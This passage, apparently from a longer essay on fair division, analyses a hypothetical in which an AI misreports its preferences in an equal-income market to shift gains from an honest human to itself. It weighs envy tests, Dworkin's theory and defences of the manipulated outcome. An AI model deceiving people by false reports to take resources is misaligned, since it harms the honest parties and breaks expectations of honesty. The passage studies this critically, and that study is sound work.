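The AI can manipulate the division this much and still pass the envy test partly because nobody in the example has tastes between the AI's and the human's. Thomson reports Varian's theorem about markets with a continuum of participants whose tastes vary continuously. If a division is efficient and free of envy, and the bundles change smoothly from one participant to the next, it must be an equal-income outcome. A manipulated division there would therefore have to waste goods, make somebody envious, or give people with nearly the same tastes quite different bundles. Only manipulators would feel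 any envy, so the theorem gives honest participants no extra protection. But it does imply that the puzzle is sharpest when an AI's tastes are far from everyone else's.

### Envy between coalitions

In 1974, Varian proposed a stronger version of the envy test that applies to groups. One group envies another if it could divide the other group's goods, scaled to its own size, among its members so that some were better off and none worse off. Thomson lists several variants, including some that compare only groups of equal size and others only groups with no members in common.

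The market with nine copies fails all these variants after the copies lie. The human and one copy together hold 0.11 units of good 1 and 0.23 of good 2, while two other copies together hold 0.22 and 0.19. If the first pair had the second pair's goods, the human could take 0.16 units of good 2 and get a value of 1.60 instead of 1.30. The copy could take the rest and get 2.32 instead of 1.40.

With only one AI and one human, the manipulated division passes the variant that requires groups of equal size but fails the one that lets groups differ in size and overlap. It fails because the AI and the human would both gain from sharing two bundles like the AI's.

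A group of only honest participants never envies another group. At the final prices, any group's goods cost one budget per member, and bundles that made one honest member better off and none worse off would cost more than that in total. So if a manipulated division fails Varian's group test, the envious group includes someone who misreported. In the example, the human can belong to an envious group only if it also includes a copy from the bloc that caused the loss.

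The group test is therefore more useful for showing that a division isn't a true equal-income outcome than for stating the human's own grievance. Varian proved that in a market with a continuum of participants, the efficient divisions that pass the test are exactly the equal-income ones.

An operator could not enforce the test, because it would have to use reported preferences, and every outcome of the market passes the test under those preferences. Lahiri (1989), in *Coalitional Fairness and Distortion of Utilities*, studies a game in which participants report utilities and the outcome is fair between coalitions according to the reports. Any equal-income outcome for the true utilities is a Nash equilibrium outcome of this game. Strategic reporting can therefore still lead to the honest result, but the theorem doesn't establish that it will.

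### Equal permission and equal ability

The first premise rests on the rules being the same for both parties. The human was also free to misreport, and doing so could have raised their utility from 10 to 11.05 if the AI had been honest.

Both participants are allowed to misreport, and after the AI's best lie they also have the same options. Both reports are then (3, 10), and the bundles a participant can get by changing their report depend only on what the other one reported. The best of these bundles is worth 11.05 to the AI and 6.5 to the human. On this view, the human had the same opportunities as the AI but happened to value them less.

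But the options match only because the AI copied the human. If it had reported its own values, the human's options would have included all of good 2 together with a third of good 1. The AI got good options because the human reported truthfully, but its own false report left the human with poor ones. The human was equally free to misreport, but that freedom was of little use because misreporting well would have required forecasting the AI's tastes and calculating a response, which a superintelligent AI can do far more easily than a human.

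The AI's lie moves 35% of good 2 from the human to the AI, and the human gets nothing in return. A defender of this division might answer that every market rewards some kind of ability, and that nobody calls it unfair when people who know their own tastes well choose better bundles than people who don't. But someone who chooses well at given prices takes nothing from the others.

The operator could make participants more equal in their ability to manipulate by giving everyone equally good software for misreporting, but this wouldn't reliably restore the division that honest reports would produce. Thomson (1979) observes in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games* that when everyone manipulates, some gain, others lose, and the outcome is generally not the one the procedure was meant to produce.

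He cites a theorem by Hurwicz about two traders, two goods and strictly convex preferences. For each equilibrium outcome, there is a price at which both traders get a fraction, between none and all, of the trade they would truly want. These outcomes include the honest one and no trade at all, so two equally skilled manipulators who start from an equal split could end up gaining nothing from the market.

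Other rules work better when everyone cheats. *Let them cheat!* (2012) examines one that equalises participants' sacrifices. Under certain conditions on preferences, the rule's equilibrium outcomes are exactly the constrained equal-income divisions for people's true preferences, which are free of envy according to Thomson's survey. This result supports the appeal to symmetry when everyone cheats competently, but it doesn't help a human who reports honestly in a market where only the AI cheats.

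### Talent and true costs in Dworkin's theory

Dworkin's theory seems to count against the AI. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) summarises his rule that a distribution should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". Skill at moving prices is an endowment in this sense, like any other talent. The human in the running example made no choice that explains the loss, unless telling the truth counts as a choice.

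The distinction is less clear when an AI bids for a user. The user could call the advantage of a better agent a reward for ambition if they gave up other things to pay for it, but not if they got it through wealth or luck.

Dworkin's second reason concerns what other people give up when one person receives a share. An article from the Mises Institute quotes him as measuring the resources devoted to one person's life by "how important, in fact, that resource is for others". The words "in fact" matter because someone who makes a false report misstates that importance.

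With only two parties, one can apply this measure directly by calculating what share of the whole stock's value each party assigns to the other's bundle.

| Division | AI's bundle, at the human's true values | Human's bundle, at the AI's true values |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 23% | 23% |
| After the AI's best lie | 50% | 15% |

When both sides report honestly, each side's share deprives the other of equally little value. After the AI lies, its share deprives the human of half the value the human could have had, while the human's share deprives the AI of only 15%. The market still charges each of them 10. The manipulated prices match the human's true values, so the AI pays the right relative prices for what it takes. The human pays prices that misrepresent what the AI gives up, because the AI exaggerated how much it wants good 2.

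Hurwicz's result on misreporting appeared nine years before Dworkin's essay, and Varian (1985), in *Dworkin on Equality of Resources*, complains that economists' insights into such questions rarely reach people outside economics. Strategic bidding does come up in teaching notes from Pomona College, which record that two members of a class showed how a bidder could force a better offer by hiding the price they were willing to pay. The class didn't establish that this would seriously damage Dworkin's project, though the notes suggest that it should.

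How serious the manipulation is depends on the auction's purpose. If the auction is a thought experiment, we can assume truthful bids, and it still defines what an equal share would be. The manipulated division then fails to carry out Dworkin's theory, so it isn't a counterexample to it. If the auction is a procedure for dividing real goods, it needs participants who bid truthfully or who can't profit from doing otherwise.

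### The dispute over the baseline

The remaining defence of the manipulated division is that the human received as much as they could claim. Two people with equal claims to a stock can each demand half of it. Anything beyond that comes from trade, which is valuable only because their tastes differ. On this view, the AI has no duty to trade on terms that suit the human. The human entered with a claim worth 6.5 and left with goods worth 6.5, so the AI wronged nobody by keeping the gains from trade.

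This view needs an argument that people are entitled to an equal split. Thomson avoids calling a division that meets the equal-split floor "individually rational" because the phrase suggests such an entitlement, which he says may not be legitimate. But he cites Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler, who gave reasons why people would agree on equal division in John Rawls's "original position", where they choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society.

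Even if the entitlement is real, it is a different standard from the absence of envy. Thomson notes that with more than two participants, a division can give everyone at least the value of an equal split and still leave some envious. Someone who relies only on the equal-split floor must accept those divisions, as well as the reverse of the AI's lie, in which the human takes all the gains and the AI gets 6.5.

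The opposing view is that the operator promised participants more than the floor of an equal split. If the equal split were all they could expect, the operator could have handed it out without asking for reports. It asked for reports so that it could divide the gains from trade at prices that reflect everyone's demand. On that understanding, the human reported accurately, and the AI used the report to take the gains, which produced the same division that openly unequal incomes would have.

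This view also has problems. Nobody can observe what the honest prices would have been, so the operator can't easily tell whether a division meets the standard. And if honest reports define what each participant should get, they limit gains as well as losses. The honest copy outside the bloc of eight gets 1.55 because the others lied, instead of the 1.30 it would have had in an honest market. To be consistent, anyone who holds this view would have to treat the extra 0.25 as a windfall to which the copy has no claim.

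Some of the disagreement is about what the operator says beforehand. If it announced that strategic reports were allowed and that honest participants could count only on the value of an equal split, the human could no longer complain of a broken promise, and would still do at least as well as under an equal split. The human could still complain of unequal ability, because knowing that the AI may manipulate prices would not make the human any better at responding.
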